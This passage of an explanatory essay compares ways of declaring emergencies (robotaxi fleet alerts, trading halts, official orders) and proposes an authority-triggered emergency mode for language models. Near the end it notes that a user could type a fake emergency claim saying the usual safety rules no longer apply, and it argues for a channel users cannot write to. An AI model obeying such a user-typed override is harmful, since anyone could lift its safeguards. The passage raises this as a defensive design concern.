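| Delay | Reacts at once, but only to its own surroundings | Waits for enough reports | Waits for someone to decide |
| False alarm | Usually affects one system | Affects a whole fleet | Can affect every company |
| Scope | Too narrow | Misses problems outside its own service | May draw the zone badly |
| End | When its surroundings look normal | When staff remove the mark | When the order expires or an official lifts it |
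| Unrecognized crisis | May react to part of it | May detect a pattern | Gives no signal |

**Late or political declarations.** Officials may hesitate to declare an emergency because doing so is expensive or embarrassing, or declare one too readily to get rid of an unpopular service. In January 2020, the World Health Organization's expert committee split over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency, and the organization declared one a week later. A fixed rule like the 7% limit removes this discretion, but someone has to choose a suitable number before the crisis, and few emergencies have a measure as clear as a stock index.

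**False and forged signals.** In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a false warning of a missile attack and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Under California's law, dispatchers, police and other first responders can send orders using "commonly available communication methods", and companies have two minutes to act, which leaves little time to check whether a message is real. A company can use the 30-day preparation period to agree on a secure channel, but orders given in the street have no such protection. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what happens if the person who waves a car through a red light isn't a police officer.

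An emergency zone can cover the wrong area. Cars may stop just outside a zone that is too small and block the fire engines' approach, while people inside a zone that is too large can't get a ride out if they need one. The operator can help set the boundary, because its cars may already have found which signals are dark. Under the California law, information goes the other way, from officials to companies. The DMV's new rules do require companies to report when several of their cars get stuck at the same time, but those reports are for oversight and don't help a dispatcher during the emergency.

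A temporary measure with no set end can easily become the normal way of operating. A trading halt ends after 15 minutes unless the fall is severe enough to close the market. California's orders to leave an area must include an initial duration, which forces someone to decide whether to extend them. A blackout mark needs a similar expiry time, perhaps with a rule that removes it early if cars start to detect working signals.

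Despite their delays, monitors on data and errors are most valuable in crises that nobody has declared yet. The economists who officially date US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A lender that waited for the announcement would have used its old models for a year. Similarly, a hospital may see unusual cases early in an epidemic, before any authority knows there is a new disease.

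Public declarations and fleet-wide alerts are more useful together. A declaration can make a monitor more sensitive, and an alert can prompt an operator to call the city. But a system that changes its behavior only after an official declaration would be unprotected in crises that officials are slow to recognize.

### An emergency mode for language models

A declaration could give a language model information missing from its inputs. If the software added a notice that the power had been out in the user's area since 1:09 PM, the model could warn someone asking about a pharmacy's hours that the pharmacy may be closed. It could also direct people with urgent medical questions to a working phone line. Operators of AI agents could require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, although the approvals might create another queue.

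Location is a poor guide to who needs such a mode. During an emergency in San Francisco, a woman in Chicago might ask about her father's oxygen machine there, and a user in the city might want help with a poem. The mode would have to depend on the subject of the conversation as well as the user's location.

The signal would also have to arrive through a channel that users can't write to. Otherwise anyone could type that the government had declared an emergency and that the usual safety rules no longer applied. Even a genuine order to a chatbot might be harmful, because it could restrict what millions of people can learn about a war or a disputed election, whereas sending robotaxis away from a fire only restricts where cars go. A notice that only adds facts, names its source and expires after a set time would be much harder to abuse than an order to withhold answers.

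No major developer appears to have published an emergency mode that a public authority can activate. The nearest precedents are developers' own measures for elections. In 2024, OpenAI had ChatGPT direct people who asked how to vote in the US to an official information site, and Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about elections. Both companies knew the election dates months ahead, but they wouldn't have that notice of an earthquake.

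The closest legal provision is in the European Union's Digital Services Act. During a serious threat to public security or health, the European Commission can require very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether they are contributing to the threat and to limit any contribution. The requirement can last up to three months and be extended once by up to three more, and the companies choose the specific measures. It applies to a chatbot only if the service falls into one of those categories. A California law passed in 2025 covers the most advanced AI models directly. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but it doesn't create a way for that office to signal to the models that a crisis has begun.
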